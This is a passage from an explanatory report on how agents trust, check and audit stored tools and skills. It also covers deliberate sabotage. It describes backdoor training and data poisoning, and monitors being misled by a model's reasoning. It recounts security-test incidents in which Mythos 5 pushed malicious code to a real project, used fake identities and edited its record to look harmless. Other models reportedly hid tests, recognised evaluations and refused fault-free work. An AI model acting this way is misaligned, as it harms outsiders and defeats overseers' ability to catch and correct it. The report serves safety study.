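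*The Tool Illusion* (2026) gave web-browsing agents tools written by models of different strengths, and measured how much the agents benefited, not whether they noticed wrong results. GPT-5-nano, which was weaker than all the models that wrote the tools, was the only agent that benefited in every setting. The weakest model may gain the most consistently from good tools but also be the least likely to catch a bad one.

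Weak executors can fail to follow even correct instructions. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) examined runs that weak models failed despite having a skill, and found that in 86% of them the model had broken a requirement stated in the skill. Adding "check that the total looks reasonable" to the converter's skill may therefore achieve little. A check can also be too shallow. In a spreadsheet task described in *Skill Transfer* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked only that the file recalculated without errors. It never reopened the file to inspect the cells it had changed, so its check would not have caught wrong numbers.

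One experiment would give a cheap executor a strong model's tools, some with naturally occurring bugs, and count how often it flags wrong results and how often it flags correct ones. The experiment could also tell the executor which model wrote each tool. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by labelling false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. The models repeated the false results about equally often under every label, which suggests that naming the model that wrote a tool might not make much difference either.

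### Withholding doubtful results

Instructions to the executing model have helped only modestly in the recent studies. Yang's best prompt for arithmetic told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and reduced the share of false results they repeated from 40.2% to 30.4%. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports much larger improvements from taking the decision away from the model.

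One study examined online services that ignore part of a request. For example, an agent asks how many records in a catalogue meet two conditions, but the service ignores one condition and returns a number that looks normal but is too high. When the researchers sent 15 public research services requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, 11 returned a misleading result without reporting an error.

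Nothing in such a response shows that it is wrong, so the software that runs the agent's tool calls sends extra queries. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks how many of this year's invoices are in yen. The software also asks how many are not in yen and how many there are in total. If N is the number that the service returns, then

N(this year, in yen) + N(this year, not in yen) = N(this year)

A working service might return 2, 998 and 1,000, where the first two results add up to the third. A service that ignores the currency returns 1,000 each time, so its results fail to add up in this way.

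Dip and colleagues then compared three ways for the software to handle a count that failed this test. The software could pass the count on with a warning, add to the warning permission for the agent to answer "cannot be determined", or withhold the count and accept only numbers that had passed the test. The table gives the share of faulty runs in which the agent reported a wrong number.

| Response to a failed test | Seven open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
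| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission not to answer | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Value withheld | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Most of the models noticed the warning but still reported the number. In the open-weight group, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound results to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing models not to answer changed this for only some of them, and error rates in the open-weight group ranged from 0% to 59%. When the prompt urged caution and allowed models not to answer, but gave no evidence of a failed test, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

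The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are mixed evidence on whether stronger executors do better. It was the most accurate of the three GPT-5.6 models on fault-free tasks, but it gave the most wrong answers when there was a fault, perhaps because it was also the most likely to finish the task. Once it had evidence of a fault, it used that evidence much better than the other two did. When the researchers told all three models to run the test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average. But the models then got only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks right, compared with 92.1% normally, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

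Withholding didn't reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks, but it rarely led to a correct answer on faulty ones. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the open-weight models said that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all requests involved a fault, the agents would answer 67% of all requests and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without the test, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Using the test is usually preferable for a tool that runs unattended, but somebody has to deal with the third of requests that go unanswered.

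The method also depends on finding a rule that a correct tool must obey and a faulty one breaks. On six new types of fault, the software reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults left the sums consistent. Similarly, a converter with the yen bug still obeys the rule that doubling an invoice should double the result. Comparing the result with the amount that left the company's bank account would catch the bug, because the bank's figure doesn't depend on the converter.

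### Tools that go out of date

A tool can pass every test when the library stores it and become wrong later without anyone changing it. Suppose the converter gets its rates from an online service that quotes euros per yen, and the service starts quoting euros per 100 yen. The code still runs, but every yen amount comes out a hundred times too large.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 49 published skills and found that 22 contained at least one assumption that no longer held, such as an old package version or a web address that had moved. Its monitoring system looks for these outdated assumptions without running the skill. It lists the outside facts that the skill mentions, and a language model identifies which of them the skill relies on. For example, a skill relies on a version number in an installation command, but not on the same number in a comment.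 The system then checks only the facts the skill relies on, using public package registries and live web addresses.

The system flagged 14 of the 49 skills. According to labels fixed in advance, 12 of those were out of date, a precision of 86%, and the system missed the other 10 outdated skills. The researchers later concluded that the remaining two flagged skills were out of date too. They also built a benchmark of 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change, and in 599 of them the change was harmless. The system raised no false alarms on these, whereas a simpler method that checked every address and version it found had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The system did much better than the executors in Kraishan's trials, but checking a version number is much easier than judging a result.

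In one breakdown of the results, the monitor found every changed address and version number, but only 60% to 67% of changes to configuration, data formats and outdated functions. This is a problem because the executor may also miss some of these changes. A missing web address usually produces an error message when the tool runs, so the executor would probably notice it without the monitor, but a change in what a number means, as with the exchange rates, may produce no error message.

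Finding the exact cause makes repair much easier. A model that knew only that a skill was out of date repaired it in one round 10% of the time, compared with 78% when it knew which assumption had failed. These figures come from a strict check that the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the repaired skill works.

In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can keep skills current when told exactly what has changed. They prepared skills for 57 software projects and gave six agents the complete record of code changes for each of 105 new releases. The agents had to revise only the lines that a release had made wrong. A typical set of skills had 92 outdated lines. The score combines the share of outdated lines that the agent changed with the share of its changes that were to outdated lines, so missed lines and needless edits both lower it.

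Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 69.7 out of 100, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest, with 29.9. GPT-5.4 caught the most outdated lines, 74.6% on average, but about 44% of the lines it changed were not outdated. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files needed changes raised the average score only from 32.8 to 45.0. Newer models may do better. The tests also covered only releases known to make some skills outdated, so the results don't show how often an ordinary release does so.

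Agents keep retrieving an outdated skill because its description still matches their tasks. Duan and colleagues recommend that each skill be labeled with the release it was written for. If a different release is installed, the library software could then withhold the skill until someone has checked it. For an online service that changes without a new version being announced, the company would need to run a few known cases regularly, including a yen invoice.

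## Tests and company risk reports on deliberate sabotage

In the experiments so far, author models made honest mistakes or copied faults that someone else had written, but a model might also put a backdoor into a tool on purpose. How much a company should worry about this depends on whether a model can be made to write backdoors, whether one would do so unprompted, and whether anyone would notice. Researchers have already trained models to write backdoors. Evidence of unprompted sabotage comes mainly from a few incidents during security tests, and evidence on detection comes largely from AI companies' reports about their own models.

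### Models trained to write backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert security flaws when it gave another. They then put the models through standard safety training, which rewards good behaviour or provides examples of it. The models still inserted flaws when the year changed, and the hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. In another experiment, with a different hidden behaviour, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out bad conduct and trained the model not to misbehave in response. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so the behaviour remained but became harder to find.

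The study shows that a model can pass safety training and still write backdoors. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

An outsider might plant the behaviour by poisoning the training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a victim's computer to run an attacker's code. This risk applies to any company that downloads an open-weight model as a cheap executor, or trains one further on outside data.

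Screening the data first may not be enough. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor in small models once clean data is added. If the result holds for larger models, testing each dataset separately would not show what a model learns from the combination.

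According to NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" in a model's behaviour. If a poisoned model writes code for a tool library, a reviewer can at least check that code for the flaw.

### Malicious code that nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave the most detailed account of a model submitting malicious code unprompted. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks.

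An agent took action against real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found nothing similar in the 44 runs with the other five models.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target depends on. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

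One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. The agents had improvised a crude shared library, and its contents came from unauthorised activity.

The conditions explain part of this. The task was hard, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. It had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. The conditions also do not explain why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, although some of the other models may have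 lacked the skill rather than the inclination.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four more incidents, all from its own security tests. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database. This case is more relevant to tool libraries because stored Python tools often depend on PyPI packages. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

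No model sabotaged its assigned work in these incidents. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while trying to complete its task. A bookkeeping agent that writes a currency converter has no obvious reason to do anything similar, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how much Mythos 5's actions depended on the information it had. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The institute's researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part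 in the exercise. The model then continued the task, while software without internet access made up the responses to its commands. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and about what the task allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have had more effect.

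Five other models also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three models. Even so, a model's answer about whether an action is acceptable seems to be a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task. Similarly, the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested at ETH Zurich could often identify a flaw when asked about bugs but rarely mentioned it otherwise.

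To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers measured how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
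| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller. It did attack more often in the replays, which began when the attack was almost ready. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also rarely started an attack in the simulated challenges, but they often continued one that the summary described as under way. This is a reason to be careful whenever an agent picks up a plan or notes from earlier work, as agents that share a library do.

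Tests like these are also hard to interpret because models may recognise them. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real project. Recognition can also make a model look better than it is. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that somebody might be testing its conduct, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better judgement or are better at spotting a test.

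### How the institute and Anthropic explain it

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were frequently poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had no access to details of the model's training that could confirm it.

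Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents after first taking a milder one. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the conduct reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. In tests that hid the earlier steps, other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to interpret the same outputs as signs of a real system.

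Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside the institute's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations differ on why newer models attack less. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the first, since adding training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but this doesn't rule out the second.

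The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's simulation of a challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the institute's 100 challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests count different actions and constrain the agent in different ways, so neither figure is a general rate.

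### Whether anyone would notice

A backdoor in a library does the most harm if it stays hidden for a long time. Anthropic considers a version of this risk in its published risk reports, under the name "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". A misaligned model is one whose goals or conduct conflict with what its developer intends. A model that writes much of an organisation's important code could leave a hidden weakness in it that a later, more capable model could exploit. The first model would not need to do any further harm itself.

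Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It considered eight routes to catastrophe, including code backdoors, and focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Four general arguments supported the rating:

- Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals.
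- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans made ambitious harm very difficult under the company's security and monitoring, which included checks on proposed code changes.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It described the model as apparently the best-aligned that Anthropic had released, but far more capable and more often left to work by itself. The assessment separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. A better-aligned model can therefore still pose a greater risk if its attempts are rarer but more likely to succeed. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes,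 which it considered tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

The April assessment acknowledges that a clean record would prove little if a model were determined not to be caught and misbehaved only in ways that would stay unnoticed for many months. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see less careful failures first. Mythos Preview was more capable, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models.

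SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The August assessment also covered an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff used heavily. Anthropic's main argument was still that the models probably could not undermine oversight in secret. It treated deliberately engineered faults, such as backdoors from poisoned data, as a separate and low risk, partly because it considered them hard to insert undetected. Balcells Obeso's experiment, published two months later, somewhat weakens that reason, although it involved only a small model.

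These ratings are of limited use to a company with a tool library because they don't include probabilities and they concern contributions to catastrophes, not losses from a bad invoice. The definition also changed between February, when it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, and April, when it excluded "honest mistakes". The rating rose in April even though it covered fewer kinds of failure.

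### An outside review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which used the same eight routes and four arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed that code backdoors added little to the risk of catastrophe, and found the evidence and reasoning on that route sufficient. It was less satisfied with the reasoning on some other routes, including the one in which a model poisons its successors' training data.

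METR had two major objections to the case as a whole. It said that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave well in them, which would weaken the evidence about its goals. It also said that Anthropic had not shown convincingly what the limits of the model's abilities were, because its main evidence was a small survey of its own employees. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from its testers. That claim matters most for backdoors, because a backdoor is useful only if its author can keep it secret.

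When Anthropic explicitly told Opus 4.6 to carry out a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention, the model did so significantly better than earlier models. METR thought further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had problems and that the true performance was probably lower.

METR read the five passages Anthropic withheld from the public and thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to drop or soften its criticisms. This access makes METR's review much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but outsiders can't fully check a judgement that depends partly on private correspondence. The review also covers only Opus 4.6, not Mythos 5 or the models since.

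METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a security test in January 2026. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in testing and not in public use. But Anthropic's first search of its records missed the break-in, and the company found it only in August, seven months after the test, even though Anthropic says the model never tried to conceal it.

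Automated monitoring has similar gaps. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A reviewer of stored tools faces the same problem if the model that wrote a tool also explains its code. It would be safer to judge the code and its behaviour before reading the explanation.

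### Are ordinary bugs the bigger risk?

A sceptic could reply that deliberate sabotage is a distraction, and that a company with limited time should spend it on better tests. None of this evidence includes a model that hid a backdoor of its own accord in a tool it had been asked to write. Ordinary faults turn up in almost every experiment, and in Shao and colleagues' tests about a third of the risky tasks ended badly because of a flaw in the stored tool.

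However, sabotage could do far more damage each time than an ordinary bug. If one tool in 20 contains a bug that costs $1,000, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000, or $50 per tool. Backdoors that cost $10 million each would produce the same expected loss if only one tool in 200,000 contained one. Nobody knows whether the true rate is above or below that, and a company with a few hundred tools could go years without finding a backdoor and still not know. The rate of nine runs in 43 from the institute's test isn't a usable estimate, because it comes from agents whose job was to break into a network.

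A capable model that hides a backdoor in a tool could also design it around the known tests, which an ordinary bug can't do. Most of the effort should still go into ordinary faults if the tool can do nothing worse than misstate a hotel bill. But a tool that can make payments or read passwords could cause losses large enough to justify protection against sabotage, even if sabotage is very rare.

The incidents also suggest that an author model is more likely to cheat to finish its task than to carry out a long-term plot. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns during training to write code that produces a test's expected answers, then does the same in real use. A converter written this way would return the right totals for the invoices in its test and unreliable totals for all others. The fault is deliberate in a sense, but it requires no hostile goal or later accomplice. Testing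 the converter on invoices the author model has never seen would expose the fault, along with many accidental bugs.

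## Surveys of public skill libraries and tests of review

A company can also fill its library with skills strangers have published. Public marketplaces and code repositories hold millions of these skills, and anyone can download them, so researchers and security firms have counted how many are faulty or malicious. Private libraries, including those a company's own agents write, are much harder to study.

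### What the surveys counted

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025, they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short or non-English files, and skills whose source had disappeared. Scanning programs flagged 12,847 of these for suspicious code or wording, such as a command that sends data to an outside address. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each flagged skill and judged that 8,126 of them, or 26.1% of all 31,132 skills, contained a real weakness.

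The model's classifications varied slightly between runs, so the researchers estimated the true share at 23% to 30%. Two security specialists also labelled 200 skills by hand. The system flagged 82.5% of the skills they considered vulnerable, and 86.7% of its warnings matched their labels. Adjusting the 26.1% of skills flagged for these error rates gives 27.4% (26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825), so the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

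A skill can have a weakness without being malicious. The 26.1% includes skills that steal passwords, carelessly written skills, and skills that merely install a package without specifying an exact version. The researchers rated 5.2% of the skills as high severity, which they take as a strong sign of malicious intent. However, the rating depends only on which pattern the skill contains, and a legitimate security tool can contain the same pattern.

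A second survey with the same lead author, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked for deliberately malicious skills. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. They flagged 4,287 using text patterns and a language model, then ran each flagged skill in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection. The marketplaces removed all 157.

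The true number is probably higher, because each sandbox trial lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers re-examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that the software had flagged but the trials had not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that rate holds for all 4,130, the survey missed about 78 malicious skills, and their share rises to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that runs only under conditions the trial never met. Such code may well be harmless, but a backdoor triggered only by one supplier's name would look the same in a one-minute trial.

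Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe a February audit by their employer, Snyk, which sells security scanners. They scanned 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. The scanner reported at least one problem in 36.8% of the skills and a critical problem in 13.4%. The team manually confirmed that 76 skills were malicious but did not have time to check every skill the scanner had flagged.

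Two other counts cover more skills. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces. Its software flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those as malicious. ESET, an antivirus company, examined roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. The company classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

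| Survey | Skills examined | Flagged | Judged malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% (any weakness) | Not assessed |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3,984 | 13.4% (critical problems) | 76 (1.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 0.4% | 400 (0.27%) |
| ESET, as reported by Expert Insights | about 900,000 | 2.8% | over 3,000 (0.3%) |

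VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) drew on 35,878 skills that people had submitted for analysis. The collection is useful for studying how attacks work but not for estimating what share of public skills is malicious, because people may be more likely to submit files that look suspicious.

### Why the percentages differ

Most of the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Suppose a published skill fetches exchange rates from a website, using a package without specifying its exact version. *Agent Skills in the Wild* could count it because of the package, and Snyk could count it because it reads outside content. *Do Not Mention This to the User* would count it as malicious only if it did something harmful when the researchers ran it, and both of them judged the harm deliberate.

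Published counts of malicious skills sometimes include skills that were not confirmed to be malicious. Snyk's (2026) headline announcing its audit referred to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but the audit counted 1,467 skills with a problem of any kind. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) refers to 620 malicious skills in the *MalSkills* data, although manual review had confirmed only 400.

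The share of malicious skills also varies by marketplace and month, because it depends heavily on whether one prolific attacker has targeted the marketplace and whether the operator has cleaned up since. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report from March 2026 that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the marketplace. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of its confirmed cases to one actor. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, though it warns that attackers can inflate download counts.

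Snyk, ESET, Cisco and VirusTotal all sell security products or services, so they benefit if customers think the threat is large, though that doesn't make their counts wrong. Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are well documented, but its 13.4% figure depends on how broadly its own scanner defines a critical problem. The count of 157 comes from a mostly university-based team that used the strictest standard of proof, so it is the most likely to be too low.

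### Who wrote the skills

These surveys concern outsiders who publish harmful skills, so the 0.16% figure is almost irrelevant to the converter that a company's own agent writes. The 26.1% figure is somewhat more relevant because it includes honest mistakes, but the survey did not separate skills written by people from skills written by models.

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* reports that at least 14.4% of 138,133 public skills contained an explicit sign that an AI system had generated them. The real share must be higher, since many generated files carry no such sign. Rule-based software checks found a safety defect in 18.9% of the marked skills and 8.2% of the others. The defects included passwords written into the file, deletion commands without a confirmation step, and commands that suppress error messages, which can let failures go unnoticed.

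The researchers warn against concluding that models write worse skills than people do. Some platforms add the mark automatically, and careless authors may be more likely to leave it in. The unmarked group also contains an unknown number of generated skills. The rules mostly match keywords, and nobody checked by hand how often the safety rules were right.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 3.8 million skill files collected from GitHub in July 2026, may allow a better estimate. It names the AI assistants that developers credited as co-authors, although the researchers list the number of skills that agents write as an open question. About half the files are exact copies of another file in the dataset. Developers mostly reuse skills by copying folders from project to project without formal review, so a fault can spread without any marketplace having a chance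 to stop it.

### What scanners look for and what they find

A *pattern scanner* searches the text of a skill for code or phrases that often accompany attacks. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can't determine what the code is for. ClawHub received 108 appeals from publishers who said that security scans had wrongly flagged their skills. Zhang's team found that 63 of the appeals concerned legitimate security-auditing skills that mention passwords and keys because they search for them.

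Other scanners compare files with known malware or have a language model read the skill. VirusTotal gives Gemini 3 Flash the whole package, including any scripts that the instructions mention, and asks it to summarize what the skill does rather than repeat its stated purpose. A language model can flag a currency converter that opens a password file, which it has no reason to do. Having a model read the whole skill is useful because the harmful part is often outside the code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 84.2% of the problems in confirmed malicious skills were in the SKILL.md file.

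*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The most sensitive scanner caught nearly every malicious skill but also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. The last two columns of the table apply each scanner's rates to a hypothetical marketplace of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, which is about the share that Liu's second survey confirmed.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills | Caught out of 160 | False alarms in the marketplace |
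| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full mode) | 98.4% | 937 | 157 | about 23,400 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 46 | about 2,050 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 35 | about 100 |

With Sentry, only about one warning in 150 would be real. With VirusTotal, about one in four would be real, but it would miss most of the malicious skills. Snyk's audit had reported catch rates of 90% to 100% on critical problems, but it calculated them on the 76 confirmed malicious skills, which the team had found by checking what its scanner flagged, so high rates were almost guaranteed.

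The researchers had generated most of the malicious skills in the benchmark, but 703 came from real marketplaces. On those, the order nearly reversed. VirusTotal caught 87.9%, and a Cisco scanner that uses a language model caught 98.2%. But 81% of the 703 came from two accounts, so a scanner that recognises two campaigns can score very well. The lower figures are a better guide for a company's own library, where a faulty tool won't resemble any known campaign.

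Malicious skills have reached marketplaces that scan for them. *MalSkills* found 262 of its confirmed cases on three marketplaces that already claimed to check skills. ClawHub strengthened its screening after the attacks of early 2026, yet Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that several marketplace scanners missed malicious skills. None of these findings gives a miss rate, which would require knowing how many malicious skills the scanners stopped.

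### Models as reviewers

Stronger models do considerably better when they can run the code as well as read it. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six AI models hide security bugs in changes to 14 widely used open-source libraries. Each bug came with an exploit, an input that made the program crash. Three other AI agents then reviewed the changes without seeing the exploits and tried to repair anything dangerous. Afterwards, the researchers' software ran the exploit again, and the bug counted as caught if the program no longer crashed. This measure doesn't depend on what the model that hid the bug or the reviewer says about its work.

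The reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 working attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked after review.

| What the reviewer examined | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One change | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One change by an attacker who had seen the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A history of 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

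Long histories are harder to review partly because of their length. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the same attacks twice, once with the full history and once with only the altered changes and those that depended on them. It caught 80% with the full history and 90% with the shorter version. This is encouraging for tool libraries, since a single tool is usually short, but it's also a reason to review each tool when it arrives rather than audit a year's worth at once.

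A second reviewer from another company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed. This helps, but less than it would if the reviewers failed independently. In that case, multiplying the three miss rates within each row of the table and adding the results gives an expected total of about 4 attacks missed by all three reviewers, but the actual total was 28. Reviewers apparently tend to miss the same attacks, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes in common when they wrote programs.

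When the Claude models missed an attack, they usually approved it, whereas GPT-6-Sol usually rejected the change and then repaired the wrong piece of code, which the researchers counted as a miss. A library that refused every tool its reviewer objected to would avoid most of GPT-6-Sol's misses. GPT-6-Sol left the attacked code untouched in only 21 of the 1,088 cases, or about 2%. But in about nine of ten of its wrong repairs, its report never mentioned the planted code, so it had objected for some other reason and might also object to many clean tools, which the catch rates don't measure.

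All of the bugs in this experiment were memory faults in C and C++ code, which can crash a program, whereas the yen bug would not cause a crash. The reviewers also knew they were looking for security bugs, which probably helped. As in Sun and colleagues' study, the models in *Broken by Default* (2026) recognised most of their own vulnerable programs when asked (70 of 89).

### Human readers

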